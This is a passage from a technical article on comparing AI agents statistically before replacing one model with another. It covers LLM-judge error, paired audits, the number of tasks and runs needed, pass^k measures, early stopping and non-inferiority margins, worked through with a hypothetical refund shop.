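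Averaging four judges' scores gave the same 31% error rate, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The error rate fell to about 15% when Bodhwani and colleagues ignored score differences within the judge's sampling noise, but this left more than half of the close pairs without a verdict.

Bodhwani and colleagues also found signs that judges favour their own developer's models. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. This doesn't show which judge was biased. The difference also didn't decide the ranking, because both judges gave their top three places to OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first when the agents were ranked by the database.

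The choice of grader can also change which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports that on the web-browsing attempts in AgentRewardBench, the experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, only 1.7 points ahead of GPT-4o, while a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first.

A large difference between two models' scores is much less likely to be due to the judge's mistakes. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a set of finance tasks, a specialised agent scored 0.77 for accuracy on one kind of research and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.41. Replacing the judge, GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.6 changed Haiku's score by only about 0.04. The new judge scored only Haiku's answers, so we don't know how it would have scored the specialised agent, but the effect would have to be many times larger to close the gap of 0.36.

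An AI judge can agree with human graders at a high rate and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of each model's trials. If all its errors on one model are in that model's favour and all its errors on the other are against it, the measured difference between the models shifts by 10 points. Dorner and colleagues show that this worst case can't be ruled out without further assumptions, so 95% agreement guarantees the right order only for models more than 10 points apart.

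### Why a correction carried over from the old model fails

Since the judge's mistakes follow a formula, it is tempting to correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a calibration set, a collection of trials that both people and the judge have graded. The calibration set provides estimates of T and F, and then:

> Corrected success rate = (judged success rate − F) / J

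The correction works well if T and F are right for the model being tested. Using the incumbent's values for the candidate can make the comparison less accurate, though a team that has already labelled a few hundred of the incumbent's transcripts will want to do so. In the shop's example, T and F for the incumbent are 90% and 20%, and the candidate's judged rate is 74.6%. The formula gives (74.6 − 20) / 0.7, or 78%, but the candidate's true rate is 84%. The candidate now appears to be 2 points worse than the incumbent, compared with 1.4 points before the correction.

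The carried-over correction always leaves an error of δ / J. It removes the shrinkage but magnifies the differential error, more so when the judge is worse. With a J of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same δ of −4.2 points would produce an error of −14 points.

On the coding agents, the three judges' median J was between 0.19 and 0.38. Applying the old version's T and F to the new version made the result worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The other data in Li's study show the same pattern. The table gives the average size, in points, of the error in the difference between two agents.

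| Work judged | Raw verdicts | After the carried-over correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 20 version pairs | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Web browsing (AgentRewardBench) | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| τ-bench airline | about 7 | 28 |
| τ-bench retail | about 11 | 46 |

Dividing by a small J also magnifies sampling noise, so the error would have increased somewhat even if the judges had treated both versions alike. For the coding agents, Li estimated from simulations that noise alone would raise the error to about 1.7 times its raw value, but the actual increase was about fivefold. The correction adds less error when the judge is better. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before its outage, it raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

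Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even more misleading case on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

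Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and being suspicious if either value is low or the two differ. That would have given ample warning in the biology case, but it wouldn't have been enough on the mathematics questions. There, the two values of J were not clearly different and the models were almost exactly tied, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference of 6 to 9 points. Estimating J for the candidate also requires labels for the candidate's work, and a team with those labels can compare the models directly.

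### Auditing both models' work

The direct comparison is a paired audit. The engineers choose some of the suite's tasks at random, obtain a trustworthy verdict on both models' trials for each one, and take the difference. The verdicts can come from automated tests, a database or people who don't know which model did the work. The judge grades the whole suite, and its verdicts serve only to adjust for luck in which tasks the engineers drew:

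> Estimated difference = true difference on the audited tasks + w × (judged difference on all tasks − judged difference on the audited tasks)

The weight w sets how much the judge's verdicts adjust the audit result. Suppose the shop audits 80 of its 200 tasks and finds that the candidate succeeds on three more of them than the incumbent, a difference of +3.75 points. The judge puts the candidate two tasks behind on those 80 (−2.5 points) and three behind on all 200 (−1.5 points). According to the judge, then, the audited tasks were 1 point less favorable to the candidate than the full set. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate rises by 0.2 × 1 point, to +3.95.

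The judge's bias against the candidate affects both judged differences, so it cancels on average. This holds whatever mistakes the judge makes about each model, as long as the engineers choose the tasks at random.

PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts whatever weight makes the estimate most precise, which is close to zero for a poor judge. For the coding agents, an audit of 80 tasks without the judge gave an interval 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge with PPI++ reduced that to 14.2 points, an improvement of only 5%, while giving the judge full weight widened it to 19.8 points. The improvement with PPI++ was 13% for the web-browsing agents and about 3% on τ-bench's retail tasks, with 40 tasks audited. Concentrating the audit on tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two models differed didn't help either.

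The judge saves so little because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the discordant tasks, which one version passes and the other fails, show which version is better, and the judges were less accurate on those than on the rest. In Li's example, two versions are 5 points apart and differ on a quarter of 300 tasks. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 217 audited tasks without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit for estimates of one model's success rate. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

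The shop needs such an audit only for what it can't check in the database. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 audited tasks, since the intervals were less reliable with 20. A judge is still useful for choosing which candidates to audit, because it seldom ranks two models wrongly when they are far apart in performance.

The people doing the audit should grade whether the agent completed the task, not how satisfied the customer would be. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 τ²-bench conversations and rate the customer's likely satisfaction. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so their ratings gave essentially no information about success.

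## How many tasks and repeated runs a comparison needs

The shop's engineers have now run both models once on each of the 200 tasks. The incumbent passed 160 and the candidate 168, a lead of 4 percentage points. Premise 4 holds only if the lead is not due to chance.

Chance affects the result of a comparison through both which tasks are selected and how each run goes. Running each task several times reduces only the uncertainty from the runs, while adding tasks reduces both kinds.

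### Whether a lead of eight tasks could be chance

The engineers should start with how the two models did on each task.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 148 | 12 |
| Incumbent fails | 20 | 20 |

Only the 32 discordant tasks favour either model. Score a task +1 if only the candidate passes it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 8/200, or 4 points, and its uncertainty follows from how much the scores vary:

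> Variance of the scores = 32/200 − 0.04² ≈ 0.158
>
> Standard error = √(0.158 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points
>
> 95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 2.8, or about −1.5 to +9.5 points

The candidate could therefore be anywhere from slightly worse to much better than the incumbent. Because the engineers ran each task once, the interval already includes both kinds of chance.

For pass-or-fail results on the same tasks, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant tasks, those that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each discordant task would be equally likely to favour either one. With 32 such tasks, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would then happen about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which here would take a split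 of at least 23 to 9.

If the engineers had kept only the two totals, they would have had to treat them as coming from separate sets of tasks. The standard error would then be √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200), or 3.8 points, and the interval would run from about −3.5 to +11.5. The paired interval is narrower because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting task by task removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance. It requires only that the engineers keep each task's result for both models.

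### Why extra trials can't make up for too few tasks

Miller's paper also separates the two kinds of chance. For n tasks, with m trials of each by both models:

> Variance of the mean difference = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × m)

Between-task variance measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task. Within-task variance measures how much single trials vary on the same task, summed over both models. Running more trials per task reduces only the error from within-task variance, so it can't correct for a suite that has too many gift card tasks.

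One trial per task gives only the sum of the within-task and between-task variances, 0.158. To separate them, the engineers have to run each model at least twice on each task. A model's within-task variance is then half the share of tasks on which its two trials differ. If each model's trials differ on 10% of tasks, the within-task variance is 0.05 per model, or 0.100 in all, which leaves 0.058 between tasks. At that rate, comparing the incumbent with itself would have produced about 20 discordant tasks out of 200.

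With these variances, the 95% interval would have the following widths.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Trials by each model | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.3 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | ±3.2 points |

Running 600 tasks once each is slightly better than running 200 tasks for ever.

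How much repetition helps depends on whether the team is measuring one model's score or the difference between two models. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. They calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between trials usually exceeded variation between tasks, so repetition could help a lot in such comparisons.

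Zhou and colleagues estimated one model's score, which depends heavily on how many hard problems the test happens to contain. Wang estimated the difference between two models' scores. Most of the effect of problem difficulty cancels in that difference, so trial-to-trial variation makes up more of the variation that remains. In the refund example, unlimited trials would narrow the interval around the incumbent's score by 17% and the interval around the difference by 39%. The models' settings also differed. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random, and Wang found that low temperatures can make the variation between tasks larger than the variation between trials.

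Repetition is worth more when tasks are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most economical number of trials, and adapted to a comparison it becomes:

> Best m = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of one trial by each model)]

At the earlier prices of $0.40 and $0.60, one trial by each model costs the shop $1. If writing and checking a task costs $5, the best number of runs per task is √(1.72 × 5), or about three. If the engineers already have plenty of checked tasks, they should run more of them once each. It still makes sense to repeat some tasks, because without repeats nobody can tell how large the two variances are. Zhou and colleagues found two or three runs enough for this, and Jarmak suggests three as a workable minimum.

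### How many tasks would settle it

The engineers should choose the number of tasks before the test, starting from the smallest gain that would change their decision. They also need to choose the test's power, which is the probability that it will detect such a gain if the gain is real. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula is:

> Tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (between-task variance + within-task variance / m) / gain²

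With one trial per task, detecting a 4-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.158 / 0.04², or roughly 780 tasks. The engineers have 200, which gives them only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Even with 380 tasks, which would narrow the interval to ±4 points, they would miss the gain about half the time, because the measured gain would fall below the true one that often.

The table uses the same rate of disagreement, 16% of tasks, for gains of other sizes.

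| True gain | Tasks needed, 1 trial each | Tasks needed, 3 trials each | Tasks needed, unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 190 | 110 | 70 |
| 4 points | 780 | 450 | 290 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 1 point | 12,600 | 7,300 | 4,700 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. In the shop's cost calculation, the candidate was worth its higher price if it prevented four failures per hundred requests, but not if it prevented three. Telling those two apart would take over 12,000 tasks, because the gain must be measured to within one percentage point. The shop will have to decide without knowing which figure is right.

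Wang's paper reports that, on most of the benchmarks it covers, the variance of the difference between two models of similar ability was close to p × (1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. For an incumbent that passes 80% of tasks, that gives 0.16, almost exactly the figure in the refund example. A team can therefore use the incumbent's success rate to estimate how many tasks it needs, even before the candidate is released. Two versions of one model may well disagree less often than this estimate implies, in which case fewer tasks will do.

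As Jarmak points out, a suite with too few tasks also exaggerates the gains it does detect. With 200 tasks, a result is significant only if the measured lead is above about 5.5 points. If the true gain is 4 points, every significant result in the candidate's favour overstates it by more than a third. A company that publishes or acts on only its significant results will regularly find that new models improve on the old ones by less than its tests showed.

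### When 20 to 50 tasks are enough

Anthropic suggests starting with only 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A suite that small can detect a large difference between models. If the incumbent passes 12 of 30 tasks and the candidate passes 24, with 13 tasks gained and one lost, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.002. A small suite can also expose a plainly unsuitable candidate, such as one that sends malformed refund calls on a third of its tasks.

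A comparison can't reach significance at the 0.05 level unless there are at least six tasks that one model passes and the other fails. Even if all of these tasks favour the same model, five give p ≈ 0.06, while six give p ≈ 0.03. Two models that each pass 95% of a 50-task suite will rarely differ on that many.

Very low success rates cause the same difficulty. On the 106 business-software tasks in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 3.8% and GPT-5.5 completed 1.9%, so a difference of two tasks doubled the score.

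If a small suite shows no significant difference between two models, the true difference may still be large. Showing that a candidate is no worse requires a different kind of test. No fixed share of a large suite can stand in for the whole, either. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, found that 15% of the tasks on one benchmark were enough to reach the same conclusion as the full set about which of two agents was better, while another benchmark required 90%.

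### Related tasks count for less

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the engineers wrote the 200 tasks by taking 40 real conversations and making five versions of each, with different amounts and dates. If the candidate misunderstands gift cards, it will probably fail all five versions of a gift-card conversation, and the fifth failure adds little information. The effective number of tasks is approximately:

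> Effective number = number of tasks / [1 + (versions per conversation − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' differences on versions of the same conversation. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 tasks give about as much information as 67 independent tasks, and the interval widens from ±5.5 points to ±9.5. Miller measured this effect on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large on one test and only 10% larger on another.

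The simplest correction is to average the differences within each conversation and treat the 40 averages as the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates standard errors for related tasks and how many tasks a comparison needs.

Treating repeated runs of a task as separate tasks is a mistake. A team that runs 200 tasks five times each has 1,000 results but only 200 tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, counting every run as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to tell which was better.

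In the extreme case, a team repeats a single task many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on one coding task, detecting a particular model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, and distinguishing the agents it tested would take 39 to 113. Even after that many runs, the team would know only which agent was better at that task.

### 60,000 attempts at the same coding tasks

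*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks unchanged. The researchers ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and tested each of the twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 transcripts. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%. A company that tested that agent twice could conclude that it had improved by three points when it hadn't changed.

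Scores varied between runs even in the half of the set-ups that used temperature zero, at which a model should always choose the most probable next token and so produce the same run every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware, which depend on what else it is processing, can change which token is ranked most probable, and every later token depends on the ones before it. In one pair of runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens. One run then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

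Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to get steadier results, and it can change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's average in that harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that it can turn variation between trials, which repetition would average out, into variation between tasks, which would remain. The engineers should test each model at the temperature the live agent will use.

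Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many full runs of the suite each agent needs, again for 80% power. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so:

> Runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / gain²

Detecting a gain of 2 points therefore takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. With 500 tasks, that is 4,500 attempts by each agent for the 2-point gain and 18,000 for the 1-point gain.

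These counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed. The standard deviation comes from repeating the same tasks, so it leaves out the chance that a different 500 would have favoured the other agent. The counts are suitable for questions about these particular tasks, such as whether an agent still passes its regression suite, but they are too low for predicting performance on future work. If the between-task variance were the same as in the refund example, even unlimited runs of 500 tasks would leave an interval of ±2.1 points, and a real gain of 2 points would usually remain in doubt. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for reporting confidence intervals that leave out the variance between tasks.

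Similar totals across repeated runs can hide how much a score depends on which tasks were chosen. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts at each task per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could vary. The standard deviation of its score between sessions was about 1 point. By the same figures, a new set of 128 similar tasks would have moved the score by about 3 points.

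Repeated runs also can't average out an error that affects them all in the same way. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it hasn't measured the effect. If the shop runs the incumbent in the morning and the candidate in the afternoon, any time-of-day effect will bias the comparison, even with thirty trials of each. The engineers should alternate the two models and spread the trials over several days.

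### Passing once and passing every time

Several trials of each task also show how consistent an agent is, which its average success rate doesn't. There are two common measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If an agent passes c of the m trials a team has run on a task, the estimates for that task are:

> pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
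>
> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The suite's score is the average over its tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report these figures for two of their set-ups:

| Agent | One trial | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

A team can't work out the last two columns from the first. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in five trials on 88% of tasks, and all five times on only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because DeepSWE-preview nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

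Pass@k suits work in which software can check each attempt and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. Otherwise it overstates the agent's reliability. Brooker (2026) points out that something that works 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%. On hard work, the gap between passing at least once and passing every time can be very large. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations-research tasks three times each in the Claude Code harness. It passed 47 of them at least once and 14 every time.

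Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect a good result every time. The average success rate is still the right basis for the shop's cost calculation, since most customers ask for a given refund once. Pass^k helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. If two models both average 80%, one might always pass four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, for a pass^3 of 80%. The other might have an 80% chance on every task, for a pass^3 of 51%. The shop could send the first model's problem requests straight to an employee, but it couldn't do that with the second model because any request might fail.

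### Stopping a test early

Adding tasks and retesting until the result is significant greatly increases the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one to occur. With p at 0.22 and the candidate ahead, the engineers will be tempted to do this, retesting after every 40 additional tasks. When two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the engineers test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%.

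Rerunning only the candidate's failures has a similar effect. Some of its 12 lost tasks would pass by luck on a second attempt, but the tasks it first passed by luck would not be rerun. Both models need the same number of trials on every task, including the ones they passed.

Testing several candidates also increases the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If the shop tries four models that are all as good as the current one, the chance that at least one appears significantly different can approach 20%. *evalci* includes standard corrections, which require stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

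A team can stop early without raising the risk of a false positive if it plans its checks in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The team sets a maximum number of batches and tests after each one, using a stricter threshold that keeps the overall risk at 5%. In Pocock's version, which the paper uses, the threshold is the same at every check: about p < 0.016 for five checks, instead of 0.05. Because the threshold is stricter, the shop would have to be ready to run about 955 tasks instead of 780 to keep 80% power for a 4-point gain, though it would often finish sooner.

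The team can also plan to stop for futility, when the results so far make a worthwhile gain unlikely. If a company will switch only to a clearly better model, this may save more testing than stopping early for success, since many candidates won't be clearly better. Each batch must be drawn at random from the suite. If the first 190 tasks were all ordinary refunds, an early stop would leave forbidden refunds untested.

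Arviv and colleagues tried the method on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the examples. When two models were more than 2 points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the examples, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. In the case closest to the shop's, the test stopped once the new model was shown to be at least 2 points better than the current one, or once that looked unlikely. This took 63% of the examples on average.

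The full benchmark had 14,400 examples, so 63% of them is still about 9,000. With only a few hundred agent tasks and the shop's rate of disagreement, a test could stop early only for a difference well above 4 points. Early stopping can also make a test take longer. The shop could run all 200 refund tasks at once, but if it runs them in five batches, it has to wait for each batch to finish and for someone to grade it.

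## Better, no worse, or merely not shown to be worse

The candidate passed 168 of the shop's 200 tasks and the incumbent passed 160. Chance could explain the gap, but the evidence the shop needs in order to switch depends on whether the candidate costs more or less than the incumbent. Premise 5 holds when the size and spread of the difference are enough to make that decision.

### Three rules applied to one result

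Let D be the candidate's success rate minus the incumbent's on the same tasks, and SE the standard error of D. The margin is the largest loss the shop will accept, and the engineers fix it before the test. Teams commonly use one of these rules:

> Shown to be better: D − 1.645 × SE > 0
>
> Shown to be no worse: D − 1.645 × SE > −margin
>
> No harm detected: D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −margin

The multiplier 1.645 gives one-sided 95% bounds. Roughly, the lower bound is the worst true difference that fits the results and the upper bound is the best. Statisticians call a test for "better" a superiority test and a test for "no worse" a non-inferiority test.

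The no-worse and no-harm rules differ by a single sign, so having little data affects them in opposite ways. A small test has a large SE, which makes the no-worse rule harder to pass and the no-harm rule easier to pass.

Suppose the engineers set a margin of 2 points. Forty of the 200 tasks are high-value refunds, and on those the candidate gained one task and lost three.

| | All 200 tasks | 40 high-value refunds |
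|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate passes | 20 | 1 |
| Only the incumbent passes | 12 | 3 |
| Difference (D) | +4.0 points | −5.0 points |
| Lower and upper bounds | −0.6 and +8.6 | −13.1 and +3.1 |
| Shown to be better? | No | No |
| Shown to be no worse? | Yes | No |
| No harm detected? | Yes | Yes |

On the whole suite, the engineers can conclude that the candidate is no more than 2 points worse, but not that it is better. The result would also meet the stricter convention in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which uses two-sided 95% intervals, because the lower end of that interval is −1.5, above the −2 limit.

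On the high-value refunds, the true difference could be anything from a 3-point gain to a 13-point loss. The no-harm rule passes the candidate only because 40 tasks are too few to prove that it is worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the candidate is really 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-harm rule passes that candidate about 56% of the time, and the no-worse rule passes it less than 0.1% of the time.

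A no-harm rule is more useful with a lot of data. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use one, a one-sided McNemar test, to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. On about 25,000 benchmark questions, the test flagged a version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.79 points below the original. On the shop's 40 high-value refunds, the same test wouldn't flag a candidate that lost four tasks and gained none.

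The flagged version of Llama would still pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin because, with a standard error of 0.19 points, its true loss was unlikely to exceed about 1.1 points. Kübler and colleagues accept that a slightly worse model can be worth using if it runs faster, and they warn that a model that barely passes their test may still be slightly worse.

A compromise is to accept "no harm detected" only if the test was large enough to detect harm. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that can apply this rule, calling a result inconclusive when there is too little data. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point loss with 90% power takes about 100 trials per scenario, so a 40-task slice would probably count as inconclusive.

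Teams can easily state one rule and apply another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, which describes moving a question-answering system off Claude 3 Haiku, says the team would eliminate models with "a measurable decrease in correctness", which is a no-harm rule. In practice, the team dropped three models because their intervals included negative values, which means it required models to be shown to be better. The table applies each rule to three of the models, using results from the company's own test set and a 5-point margin chosen here for illustration.

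| Model | Difference from Claude 3 Haiku | Lower and upper bounds | Better? | No worse? | No harm detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +4.2 and +16.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | −4.8 and +6.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −15.9 and −3.6 | No | No | Yes |

Even Nova Micro passes the no-harm rule with this margin, because its results are consistent with a true loss of only 3.6 points. The team lost little by being strict, since five other models met all its requirements. It chose among them based on price, regional availability and ability to process files.

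### Choosing the margin

A margin should depend on what a loss would cost. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, advise basing it on knowledge of the field, and they recommend non-inferiority tests for candidates with some other advantage, such as lower cost. For the shop, the two prices and the cost of a failure give a starting point:

> Break-even difference = (candidate's cost per attempt − incumbent's cost per attempt) / cost of a failure

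The incumbent costs $0.40 an attempt, and each failure costs $6. A candidate that cost $0.20 an attempt would break even with a success rate 3.3 points lower than the incumbent's, so a shop that set a 2-point margin could be fairly sure of saving money if the candidate passed. The candidate in the example costs $0.60, so it needs a success rate 3.3 points higher to break even. Showing that it is no worse therefore doesn't justify the switch. The shop would need the lower bound on the difference to be above +3.3 points, but it is −0.6.

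Expensive failures call for a smaller margin, which takes more data to meet. For 80% power, the earlier formula for the number of tasks becomes:

> Tasks needed = (1.645 + 0.84)² × variance of the task differences / (true difference + margin)²

The two models disagreed on 10% of the high-value refunds, so the variance is about 0.10. If the models are equally good, the shop needs about 250 such tasks for a 5-point margin and about 1,500 for a 2-point margin. If a failed high-value refund costs $80, a saving of $0.20 an attempt covers a loss of only a quarter of a point. Testing for a margin that small would take almost 100,000 tasks. The engineers will have to accept a wider margin than the costs justify. They should say so before the test and protect those refunds another way, such as by having an employee approve them.

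They shouldn't choose the margin after seeing the results. With a lower bound of −0.6, anyone who wanted the candidate to pass could pick a margin of 1 point and make the test look strict.

A poor test also makes it easier to show that a candidate is no worse. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that can't detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of wrongly concluding "no worse" but not of wrongly concluding "better". If a suite is so easy that both models pass every task, D and the calculated SE are both zero, and the candidate meets any margin. A poor AI judge also shrinks the measured loss, even if it treats both models alike.

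Medical researchers can check for this by giving a third group of patients a placebo and seeing whether the established drug beats it. The shop could run a third model that it knows to be worse than the incumbent. If that model scores about as well as the incumbent on the suite, then passing the suite is very weak evidence that the candidate is no worse.

Small accepted losses can also add up. A shop that allows a 2-point loss at each of five releases could end up 10 points below where it started without breaking its rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with one fixed reference model, or keeping a running total of the losses allowed. The shop should keep the reference model's results, because they will be all it has to compare with if the developer retires that model.

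### Requiring every slice to pass

The whole-suite result gives little information about the high-value refunds, so the shop may want a rule that covers both. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such a rule. If a change is meant to increase music listening, the test has to show that minutes of music played rose and that podcast listening didn't fall by more than a set margin.

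Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to slices of a model's workload. Their release procedure has five steps:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent. Define the slices, the scoring and the margins.
2. Use development tasks to produce and compare candidates, then choose one and stop changing it.
3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same fresh tasks.
4. Release the candidate only if it is shown to be no worse on every slice. Otherwise keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
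5. Record the result, including any failure.

Rewriting the prompt after a failed test starts a new attempt, which needs either new tasks or a plan for repeated testing made in advance.

A team that releases a candidate only if it passes the tests on all 32 slices doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test. Suppose the candidate is unacceptably worse at gift card refunds. It would pass that test at most 5% of the time, and the other 31 tests can only block the release, so the chance of releasing it is also at most 5%. A team does need a stricter threshold if it would release a candidate for improving on any one of several measures, because each measure is another chance to succeed by luck.

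The same correction makes a no-harm rule weaker, because a stricter threshold makes harm harder to detect. In a simulation with 512 examples per slice, Zhang and colleagues tested each rule on a harmful candidate, whose loss exceeded the margin on one slice. They also tested the no-worse rule on a safe candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent on every slice.

| How often the rule released the candidate | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
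|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate, no harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful candidate, measured loss within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful candidate, shown to be no worse | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe candidate, shown to be no worse | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The contrast between 99.7% and 2.6% is real, but the harm was tiny. The candidate's score fell by 0.022 on one slice, just over the 0.020 margin, and rose by 0.08 on every other slice. Many companies would gladly release such a model. The simulation shows that the no-harm rule barely enforces its margin, but it doesn't show that companies using the rule suffer serious losses.

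The last row shows how often the strict rule rejects a candidate that is better on every slice. With 32 slices, it did so about three times in four. With 2,048 examples per slice, it almost always accepted the candidate, but that takes over 65,000 examples in all. Schultzberg and colleagues similarly note that Spotify's tests need extra power when several must all pass. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs 96% power, which takes nearly twice as many tasks per slice.

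Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice. It kept the incumbent in all ten runs, including five in which the proposed replacements were slightly more accurate on average. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, a margin of 3 points and a very cautious bound, a candidate would have had to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent to pass. No candidate could have done so, because the incumbents typically got over 90% right.

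They calculate that it would take about 6,658 examples per digit just to make the uncertainty smaller than the margin. The shop's less cautious formula gives about 700 if the models disagree on 10% of examples. Both figures are far more than most teams have for each slice.

The researchers haven't tested the procedure on frontier models, and they say their results don't establish any benefit for upgrades of large models. The argument about slices doesn't depend on the kind of model, but it's still unclear whether a company can afford enough agent tasks to use the procedure.

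### Trying many candidates on the same tasks

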